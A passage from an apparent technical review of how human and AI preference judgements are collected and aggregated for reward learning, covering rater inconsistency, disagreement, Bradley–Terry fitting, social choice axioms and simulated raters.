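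To look for these in AI feedback, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to language models and score the responses on a 100-point scale. Among 683 candidate pairs of ratings, they found 136 in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and sorted them into four types.

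| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

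All 44 cases were sampled because their scores differed, so the 57 per cent classed as non-attitudes is a share of large changes, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sorting the cases required interpretation. They considered the content, the quality of the response, the scores, and whether they could imagine a stable preference about such content. They report no measure of agreement between independent coders.

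They cite the link between content and type as support for their categories, since all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But they had called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score to another, and a greeting gives little reason, so their method mostly builds in the link. PRISM's design also suggests another explanation. Its participants saw responses from several models side by side, so someone with consistent preferences could give the same greeting 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one, because the meaning of a score would depend on the other replies.

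This matters because the 44 cases are ratings, and one reason for using comparisons is to avoid rating scales. A person who doesn't care which of two greetings is better will choose each about half the time, and a Bradley–Terry model will correctly give them nearly equal scores. These random answers waste money and add noise, but they don't bias the scores. People without a preference do more damage if they choose by something irrelevant, such as which response is longer, because a reward model can learn to do the same.

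Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such sensitivity to wording in a second dataset, PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a differently worded version 0.

They also report that inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't symmetrical noise. Part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions.

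### Swapped answers, position and format

A rater with a firm preference should notice if someone tells her she made the opposite choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had picked it. They noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

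Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chat responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After four of each person's choices, Wu presented the rejected response as the chosen one and asked the person to justify it. People explicitly objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

This is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it may seem, because participants didn't have to choose again and we don't know what they would have chosen. The page displayed only one response, so noticing a swap required remembering which of two unfamiliar texts one had just picked. Wu used language models to classify the justifications, and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant said that this wasn't the response they had selected. Some participants probably noticed without saying so, since 40 per cent showed some awareness of the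 swaps when the experiment was over, and some justifications described the response that the participant had really chosen. The result does suggest that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to check that they meant them.

Position can also influence choices. Wu recounts Nisbett and Wilson's experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. The HelpSteer2 raters favoured the second response only slightly more often than the first, so any position effect among them was much smaller.

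Even a small position effect can create a false cycle if the three items are close in quality. Suppose a rater slightly favours whatever is on the right, and she sees A to the right of B, B to the right of C, and C to the right of A. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the layout never changes, she will repeat this cycle every time, just as if she were following a circular rule. Showing each pair in both orders removes the problem.

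The format of the question can also change the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Bansal, Dang and Grover found a similar inconsistency with AI responses in *Peering Through Preferences* (2024), where the preferences implied by ratings disagreed with direct rankings about 60 per cent of the time. Their human raters tended to score dense responses higher but to favour accuracy when they compared two responses.

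A rater's scores and side-by-side choices can differ without contradicting each other. A rater who gives two responses four points out of five each may still see a small difference when comparing them directly. But if the rater gives more weight to density in one format and to accuracy in the other, repeating the question in the same format won't reveal the problem. The rater could answer consistently within each format, yet reward models trained on the two sets of answers could learn different preferences.

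### Cycles among AI judges

Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and their consistency is much easier to test. Their inconsistencies have different causes from people's, so the results can't be used to estimate how consistent people are.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models choose between long answers to the same question. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7 per cent of the sets of three answers tested, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 per cent. A judge with a fixed ranking would produce cycles at these rates if it made random mistakes on about 5, 14 and 19 per cent of pairs. Jahan and colleagues don't report how many sets they tested, so we can't calculate the uncertainty in these rates. Most of the human preferences in their dataset come from votes on internet forums, so we can't tell from them how often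 one person would form a cycle.

Random mistakes are probably not the main cause here, because Jahan and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable and took the majority of three answers for each pair. *ELSPR* (2025) suggests two other causes. Some responses may be too close in quality for the model to tell apart, and others may each be best in a different respect, such as rigour or vividness. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices reflect several rankings that are each coherent but form cycles when researchers pool them. Regenwetter explains people's choices in a similar way.

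Pokharel and colleagues had three models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's final rankings changed least from one run to the next, so a developer's choice of the most consistent model would depend on whether they checked for cycles or repeatability.

Format matters for AI judges too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the response that a model had rejected and made it sound more confident, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35 per cent of the model's pairwise choices, but only 9 per cent of the preferences implied by separate scores. They conclude that scores are more robust, though scores may be steadier partly because they distinguish less between responses. In another test, with responses that followed their instructions equally well, the models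 gave identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons. Equal scores were correct in that test, but a judge that often gives them would also miss small differences that matter.

### A study that would settle the question

None of the human studies of AI responses described here has the same person judge all three pairs in a set several times and also measures that person's mistakes separately. An affordable study could have 100 raters judge the same 20 sets of three responses in each of five sessions, held a few days apart. Each rater would make 60 comparisons per session, for a total of 30,000. The study should scatter the pairs from each set among the others, so that raters don't rely on remembering their answers, and randomize the left–right order of each pair.

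Each session should also contain some pairs with an obvious winner, such as a good summary paired with a summary of the wrong article. If a rater gets 5 per cent of these wrong, her lapse rate is about 10 per cent. Repeating some of the harder pairs within a session would show how often she changes her answer when she has had little time to change her mind. If she changes her answers more often between sessions than within one, that would suggest her preferences vary over time.

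Five sessions are enough to tell a real cycle from an accidental one. A rater who fits the Bradley–Terry model produces a cycle in a given direction at most one time in eight, whatever the responses' scores. She therefore has at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing the same cycle in all five sessions, so 2,000 combinations of a rater and a set of responses should yield at most about 0.1 such cases. If instead 1 per cent of the combinations were real cycles, and raters answered each pair wrongly 10 per cent of the time, about four would show the same cycle in all five sessions. A full statistical model could also use the cycles that recur in three or four sessions.

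The study would also help distinguish Regenwetter's explanation from Tversky's. If a rater's ranking changes from day to day, as Regenwetter suggests, her answers should be mostly transitive within a session but follow different rankings in different sessions. If she applies a circular rule, as Tversky suggests, she should keep producing the same cycle and depart from it no more often than she slips on the obvious pairs.

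## When raters disagree with each other

Even if each rater always answered a given comparison the same way, a dataset could still contain contradictions, because two raters may choose differently. If they differ because one of them has made a mistake about which response is better, collecting more answers per pair will cancel out the mistakes. But if they want different things, more answers will only give a more precise estimate of how many people want each.

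Researchers usually measure agreement by how often two raters choose the same response. In 2020, the contractors who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data in 2022 also agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI had screened them, partly for agreement with its own researchers, but members of a second, unscreened group agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time.

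Agreement does not seem to have risen much since. The raw HelpSteer2 answers from 2024 were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues' 2025 results for Skywork-Reward-V2 give a lower limit on agreement. One of their 8-billion-parameter models correctly predicted 70.6 per cent of the choices in PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences. A model can do no better than always predict the majority's choice, so the average majority on these pairs must be at least 70.6 per cent. Two randomly chosen people would then agree at least 58 per cent of the time, and perhaps much more often, since the model also makes mistakes.

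An agreement rate of 73 per cent can arise in very different ways. Raters might split 84 to 16 on every pair, as they would if each made occasional mistakes, or they might all agree on 46 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Researchers who read the disputed pairs have found causes besides carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), by Michael Zhang and colleagues, sorted disagreements by cause, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, cites it as evidence that many come from underspecified tasks, response style or refusals. For example, if a user asks for "something about Mercury", one rater may reasonably prefer an answer about the planet and another an answer about the metal.

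### Disagreement as error

Most statistical methods for combining judgements assume there is one right answer. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining several clinicians' judgements about the same patients when nobody knows the true answers. It starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority's answer, and estimates each clinician's error rates by comparing their judgements with that guess. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the more accurate clinicians, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

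Weighting raters by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time choose response A, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the ratings, the odds in favour of A are now (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 4, so B is probably better.

*Crowd-BT*, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, applies the same idea to the Bradley–Terry model. Each rater has a reliability η. If the model's scores give A a probability p of beating B, the chance that this rater chooses A is

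ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 always gives reversed answers. Christiano and colleagues' lapse rate of 10 per cent is the special case where every rater has η = 0.95.

This works well if the question has a right answer and some raters are careless. It can give badly wrong results if raters have different values. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Every rater compares every pair and makes no mistakes. If we assume that most raters are better than chance, the best-fitting Crowd-BT model gives the majority an η of 1 and the minority an η of 0. It therefore counts the minority's choices of B over C as evidence for C. Although every rater prefers B to C, the model predicts that a perfectly reliable rater would choose B over C only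 60 per cent of the time.

Developers can also reduce disagreement during data collection by giving raters guidelines. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had language models label how objective and how controversial the choice in each pair was, and write a guideline for judging it. Human raters used these guidelines when they verified pairs. On a question of fact, a good guideline should make raters more accurate as well as more likely to agree. On a controversial question, it removes some of the disagreement by specifying which qualities count.

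### Why the second choice can win

The same split, in which 60 per cent of raters prefer one response and 40 per cent prefer the other, shows what happens when a developer pools all the answers and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

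A majority prefers A to both of the others, so there is no Condorcet cycle. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58 per cent of raters will prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. B scores highest because it wins the most comparisons, and the fit depends only on how many comparisons each response wins, not on which opponents it beats.

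Ranking by average win rate amounts to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that pooled preference learning follows this rule whenever the model's input omits something that affects the answers, such as who the rater is. They assume unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a model that can give each response any score, and a penalty that keeps the scores finite.

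*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of rankings, with five people choosing a favourite colour, and calls the result counterintuitive. Whether the result is bad depends on how much each person values each option, which the rankings don't record. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 per cent put A last. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, B has an average value of 0.7 and A has 0.6. If the majority instead finds B worthless, A has 0.6 and B has 0.4.

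B's victory also depends on C, which nobody ranks first, because A would win without C in the data. Adding a second copy of C would raise B's average win rate to 80 per cent and leave A's at 60. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent near-copies from having this effect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, so A would come first. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to coordinate false ratings, but users who rate a public chatbot might have one.

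### Counting heads ignores intensity

With only two responses, the Borda count picks whichever gets more votes, however strongly the minority prefers the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but withholds information that the others need to afford college.

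*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example. For 90 per cent of people, the first response is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1. For the other 10 per cent, who find the second response offensive, the values are 0.5 and −10. The second response has a lower average value (−0.1) than the first (0.5). But if each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, 56 per cent of the answers favour the second response, so it gets the higher score.

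Now suppose the minority only mildly dislikes the second response and values it at −1. The response's average value rises to 0.8, so it is the better choice on average, but its share of the answers rises only from 56 to 58 per cent. The share changes little because stronger dislike barely affects the vote of someone who is already almost certain to vote against a response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The pooled scores do give the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The grant breaks this condition because its value varies much more from person to person than that of ordinary advice. *The Sign Estimator* makes the related criticism that standard fitting can give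 weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. It proposes a different way of combining the answers.

Giving more weight to strong preferences can mean catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that one person's unit of value equals another's, which comparisons can't establish. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit depends on the noise in a person's choices, so someone who answers more consistently would count for more.

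### Models that keep the differences

A *mixture model* assumes several types of rater, each with its own scores. Fitting it alternates between two steps, much like Dawid and Skene's method. One step estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, given her answers. The other refits each type's scores, weighting each rater's answers by those probabilities. In the 60/40 example, suppose raters give the answer typical of their type 80 per cent of the time. If a rater chooses A over B and A over C, the odds that she belongs to the larger type are 1.5 × 4 × 4, or 24 to 1.

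Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combined this procedure with DPO, training one language model per type. They tested it on simulated users who each answered 32 poll questions as a person in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan would. For each country they picked the trained model that suited it best. Compared with a single DPO model, accuracy rose from 68.1 to 71.0 per cent for Britain and from 75.4 to 76.7 for Pakistan, but fell from 73.2 to 71.5 for Indonesia and from 75.4 to 74.7 for Mexico. In all four countries, however, the preferred answers won by larger margins than with the single model.

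*Multiple latent orderings* proposed mixtures of rankings to explain cycles in language models' choices, and also fitted a mixture to human choices about whom a runaway car should kill. The best fit used the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. These could belong to different people or to people who switch between them, because the model assigns a ranking to each comparison, not to each person.

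Dividing raters into types is a simplification, since tastes probably vary continuously. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each user by a hidden variable that changes the reward, so the same response can score highly for one user and poorly for another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, *distributional preference learning*, doesn't require a record of who gave which answer. It predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts an average and a standard deviation, as in Thurstone's model with unequal spreads, so a response that divides people should get a large standard deviation. Such a model can show that a response is divisive, but not whether the people who like it also like another divisive response.

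They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each pair. In the version with averages and standard deviations, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variance in scores after training on only the helpfulness data, 77 per cent on only the harmlessness data, and 53 per cent on both. The lower figure for the combined data showed that something was missing. The researchers then used pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. The version of their model that assigns a probability to each of several possible scores did so for 13 per cent when they ranked responses by the low end of the range. Its accuracy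 on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 for the standard model. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, which probably differ more sharply than two groups of people following the same instructions.

A developer who has to release one model for everyone must still combine the groups' preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimizing the largest *regret*, which is how much worse a group fares than it would with a model trained for it alone. In the poll experiment, this reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73. The rule protects the worst-served group however small it is, and choosing to do that is a decision about fairness that the data can't determine.

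### One answer per rater is not enough

Mixture models need data that can reveal the different types of rater. Suppose half of all raters like long responses, with a weight of 2 on length, and the other half dislike them, with a weight of −2. In any comparison of a longer response with a shorter one, half the raters will pick the longer, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that the types can't be identified from one binary answer per rater, even with infinitely many raters.

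A choice among three responses can distinguish a split population from an indifferent one. If the lengths are 1, 0 and −1, the split population picks the longest 44 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the shortest 44 per cent. An indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. Raters only need to pick their favourite, not rank all three.

The general proof, which Fox and colleagues published in 2012, has several conditions:

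- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three or more options.
- Extreme weights are rare enough in the population for averages of their powers to determine the whole distribution.
- The features of the options vary freely over a region that includes zero.
- The options a rater sees don't depend on her preferences.
- There are infinitely many raters.

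The first condition brings back Debreu's problem with the Beethoven records. If the middle response loses votes because it resembles one of the others, rather than because raters are divided, the model may infer types of rater that don't exist.

In a simulation with one choice per person, Chidambaram and colleagues included two personalities with exactly opposite tastes. When people chose between two phrases, the method predicted the preferences of these two personalities with 51.5 and 55.0 per cent accuracy. When people chose among three, accuracy rose to 58.4 per cent for both, still far below the 76 and 77 per cent reached by models trained with the true types. For a third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. The third option helped where the theorem predicts, but types that are identifiable in principle were still hard to find in this limited sample.

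Asking each rater many different binary questions also works, but she has to answer at least as many questions as there are features. The proof also uses her probability of choosing each response, which can't be determined from a single answer per pair. Collecting this much data may be feasible with ten features, but not with the thousands in a neural reward model, unless raters' preferences share most of their structure.

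### What social choice theory adds

*Social choice theory* studies rules for combining individual preferences, often by asking whether a rule satisfies reasonable requirements, called *axioms*. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that when people's values legitimately differ, this approach suits reward learning better than searching for one true answer. They consider two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the learned reward ranks A above B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some possible reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward ranks the responses in the same order as that reward does.

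If every response can have any score and all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can violate both axioms, and so can rewards learned with the hinge loss or any similar convex loss.

A fitted reward can contradict a preference that all raters share. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give warmth a weight of 5 and detail a weight of 1, while 40 per cent give them −1 and −5. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses that differ by one point in warmth or one point in detail. Both kinds split 60 to 40, so the fitted weights are about 0.41 each. If one response is one point warmer and two points less detailed than another, the majority values it 3 points higher and the minority 9 points higher, but the fitted reward puts it 0.41 lower. The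 reward ranks it lower even if one comparison in a hundred is of this kind. The fitted reward violates both axioms, because it contradicts a unanimous preference and because weights of 5 and 1 would have agreed with the majority on every pair.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both. It builds on Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat by a majority. Their version allows only rankings that respect unanimous preferences and that a weighted sum can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that also accepts incomplete data and violates the axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. These results show that violations can occur but not how often, and the theorem doesn't cover a network that learns its features as it trains.

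Axioms concern order, so they don't show how much people lose when a method fails. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss. It assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and that her choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the difference in utility times a constant β. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

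When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 1 this is 1.08, for β = 5 it is 2.5, and for β = 10 it is 5. A larger β means less noise in people's choices, so with unlimited data, noisier answers allow a better guarantee. This is because a noisy rater's chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to how much she prefers it, so her choices show how strong her preference is. At β = 5, by contrast, she picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time, and she would choose fairly consistently even if the difference were much smaller.

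For large β, Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit, with a distortion of about β/2. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model has a distortion of at least about β. When the system must also stay close to its starting model, the distortion of Nash learning doesn't change, but that of reinforcement learning with a reward model can grow exponentially with β, and can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't chosen independently.

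These guarantees hold even for the worst possible population, and two replies have defended the ordinary method. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) argues that it does satisfy majority consistency under plausible assumptions about people's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. Both sides could be right if real populations are far from the worst case, but checking this requires measuring how much people value each response. A method can also do well on average while serving a minority badly, so *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks a guarantee for each group.

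### Data that would separate error from values

Suppose a dataset shows an even split between A and B, with one anonymous answer per rater. Saravanan and colleagues prove that at least three situations could produce this split. Every rater may be answering at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone may have wanted to answer "neither" and picked one only because the form required a choice. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not reveal which situation is the real one.

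Asking the same raters again identifies lasting disagreement. A rater contradicts her own earlier answers as often as she contradicts another rater's if all the disagreement is random, and never if it is all lasting. Suppose two raters disagree on 27 per cent of pairs, as InstructGPT's contractors did, but each changes her own answer on only 10 per cent. The other 17 percentage points come from lasting differences between them. Letting some of the raters abstain then shows how many had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, and it assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent apart from her lasting preference. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

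A useful study can be small. With 1,000 pairs, two raters per pair and two answers from each rater, the 4,000 answers would measure the average difference to within about three percentage points. Estimating it separately for each pair would take far more answers. The dataset has to record who gave each answer, which also lets researchers fit mixtures and rater-specific rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about raters helps, and that complete feedback from every type of rater is enough to learn the policy with the highest average reward.

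Raters may keep disagreeing because some of them are mistaken. A rater who believes that a wrong dosage is correct will choose the dangerous answer every time, and one who has misread the instructions will be just as consistent. To find such cases, researchers could ask raters for their reasons, show both sides the same evidence and clarified instructions, and repeat the comparison after a delay. If the raters now agree, the original disagreement was probably about facts or instructions. If they accept the same facts and still choose differently, they probably have different values.

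## What the learned reward is worth when the assumptions fail

Raters make mistakes, sometimes follow rules that no score can represent, and often have different preferences. Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the raters' answers anyway. The harm often depends less on the exact shape of the model's curve than on which pairs the raters compared and how the developer uses the scores.

### When the data fit the model exactly

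In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar start from the recorded comparisons instead of assuming a hidden score. They prove that the data fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent.

Suppose each record's winner is A, B or C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and its loser is drawn independently, with probability 1/3 for each. The record "A beat B" then has probability 4/21 and "B beat A" has probability 2/21, so the odds are 2 to 1. The same calculation gives 2 to 1 for B over C and 4 to 1 for A over C, which is the Bradley–Terry model with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Conversely, any set of Bradley–Terry preferences could have come from independent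 draws like these.

A developer can therefore get a perfect fit without asking anyone, by having one language model write all the winners and a weaker one write all the losers. The scores then show which model probably wrote a response, and this may not match what people prefer. If the developer instead makes each winner by correcting the loser, as with the summary with one corrected spelling mistake, the two are far from independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for such data.

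### The closest model depends on which pairs raters compare

When no Bradley–Terry model fits, training moves towards the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual loss equals a constant plus the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true and predicted preference rates, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two rates are equal. The average weights each pair by its share of the comparisons, so pairs that raters see often have more influence on the scores.

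In the earlier Condorcet example, two thirds of people prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the model gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If nobody compares C with A, the model fits the other two pairs exactly with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. It then ranks the summaries A, B, C and predicts that 80 per cent of people will prefer A to C, when only 33 per cent do.

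The table shows what happens in between, with A–B and B–C always compared equally often.

| C–A comparisons for each A–B comparison | Ranking | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 74% |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 58% |
| 1 | all equal | 50% |
| 2 | C, B, A | 43% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. Only the comparison design changes, and it is enough to reverse the ranking.

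The first row is the most worrying because nothing in the data looks wrong. When only two of the three pairs are compared, some set of scores always matches both rates. The same is true of reward-model data with only one comparison per response. The errors appear only on pairs that nobody compared. Suppose a language model starts out giving the three summaries equally often, and developers train it on the first row's scores with a penalty weight of 0.1. It will then give A 99.9 per cent of the time, although two thirds of people prefer C.

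Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could match them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about equally close to that model in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones.

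They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. For each dataset they measured *connectivity*. When connectivity is low, two scoring functions can agree on the training pairs but disagree a lot about the test responses, so training gives no basis for choosing between them. The SHP dataset had the highest connectivity and led to 78.4 per cent accuracy. Two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had much lower connectivity and led to 74.0 and 74.8 per cent, despite larger gaps between their scores. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2 per cent. The results suggest that choosing comparisons similar to the ones the reward model will face can improve accuracy by several percentage points, but four datasets are too few to establish a general rule. The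 correct answers in the test also came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose single score can't produce a cycle.

### Random answers shrink the large gaps most

Suppose raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, the lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. If one response's true score is 1 higher than another's, raters pick the better response 70.8 per cent of the time instead of 73.1. A developer who ignores the random answers will fit a gap of 0.89. If the true gap is 6, raters pick the better response 94.8 per cent of the time instead of 99.8, and the fitted gap is only 2.90. No true gap can produce a fitted gap above 2.94, because with random answers raters pick the better response less than 95 per cent of the time.

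The larger gap is still larger, but it is now only about three times as large as the other, instead of six times. If raters compare every pair equally often, the order of the responses also stays the same.

When comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs, even the ranking of the learned scores can be wrong. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true scores of 6, 5, 2.5 and 0, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. In the learned scores, A's lead over D shrinks from 6 to 2.90, while the gaps between B and C and between C and D each shrink only from 2.5 to 2.01. B therefore ends up 4.02 above D, ahead of A. Large gaps shrink more than small ones, so a response gains if raters compare it with close rivals. Some direct comparisons of A with B would move their scores back towards the right order.

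Modelling the lapse rate removes this error if the developer has estimated the rate from comparisons with an obvious winner.

### When nearly everyone agrees

The logistic loss has the opposite problem when raters are almost unanimous. As agreement rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the best gap grows from 4.60 to 6.91. This change of nine answers in a thousand moves the gap as far as going from an even split to a 91 per cent majority. Undefeated winners, which are common in reward-model data, are the extreme case.

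*Identity preference optimization*, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to Azar and colleagues (2023), replaces the logistic loss with (gap − 1)². If a share p of raters prefer the first response, the target for the gap is 1 in their comparisons and −1 in the rest, so the average loss is lowest when the gap is 2p − 1.

| Share preferring the first response | Best gap, logistic loss | Best gap, squared loss |
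|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 |

In direct preference optimization, the squared loss keeps the penalty weight β effective even when raters are unanimous. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of the winning response by at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If β is low, the model will still almost never give the losing response.

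The squared loss also gives scores a meaning when the Bradley–Terry model is false. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, without any assumption about how people choose, the score that minimizes the loss differs by a constant from the response's average win rate against the responses in the data. This win rate is again the Borda count, so the score still depends on the comparison design. In the cycle without C–A comparisons, the squared loss also ranks A above C. It barely distinguishes a 90 per cent majority from a 99 per cent one.

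Another remedy keeps the logistic curve and penalizes departures from a prior guess. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that the best gap is then finite, but its size depends partly on the penalty, as it does with other penalties on the scores.

### Simulated raters with known faults

To see how bad answers affect a trained system, researchers need to know the true reward, and simulation provides one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated raters with one fault each and used their answers to train robots on four tasks: two of walking and two of handling objects. The perfect rater always picked the clip with the higher total reward. The others departed from it in these ways:

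- One followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it was less reliable on close pairs.
- One gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.
- One skipped pairs in which neither clip earned much reward.
- One called nearly equal clips a tie.
- One gave more weight to the end of a clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model, and ran each condition ten times. The robots did fairly well with the perfect rater and with those that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the two raters that could give wrong answers. On the harder walking task, the robots did better with skipped pairs and ties than with a perfect answer to every question.

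Training on the perfect rater's answers worked, even though that rater violates the Bradley–Terry model by never making a mistake, even on the closest pairs. The rater that followed the model exactly caused problems in training. So in these experiments, the number of wrong answers mattered more than whether the learner modeled them correctly.

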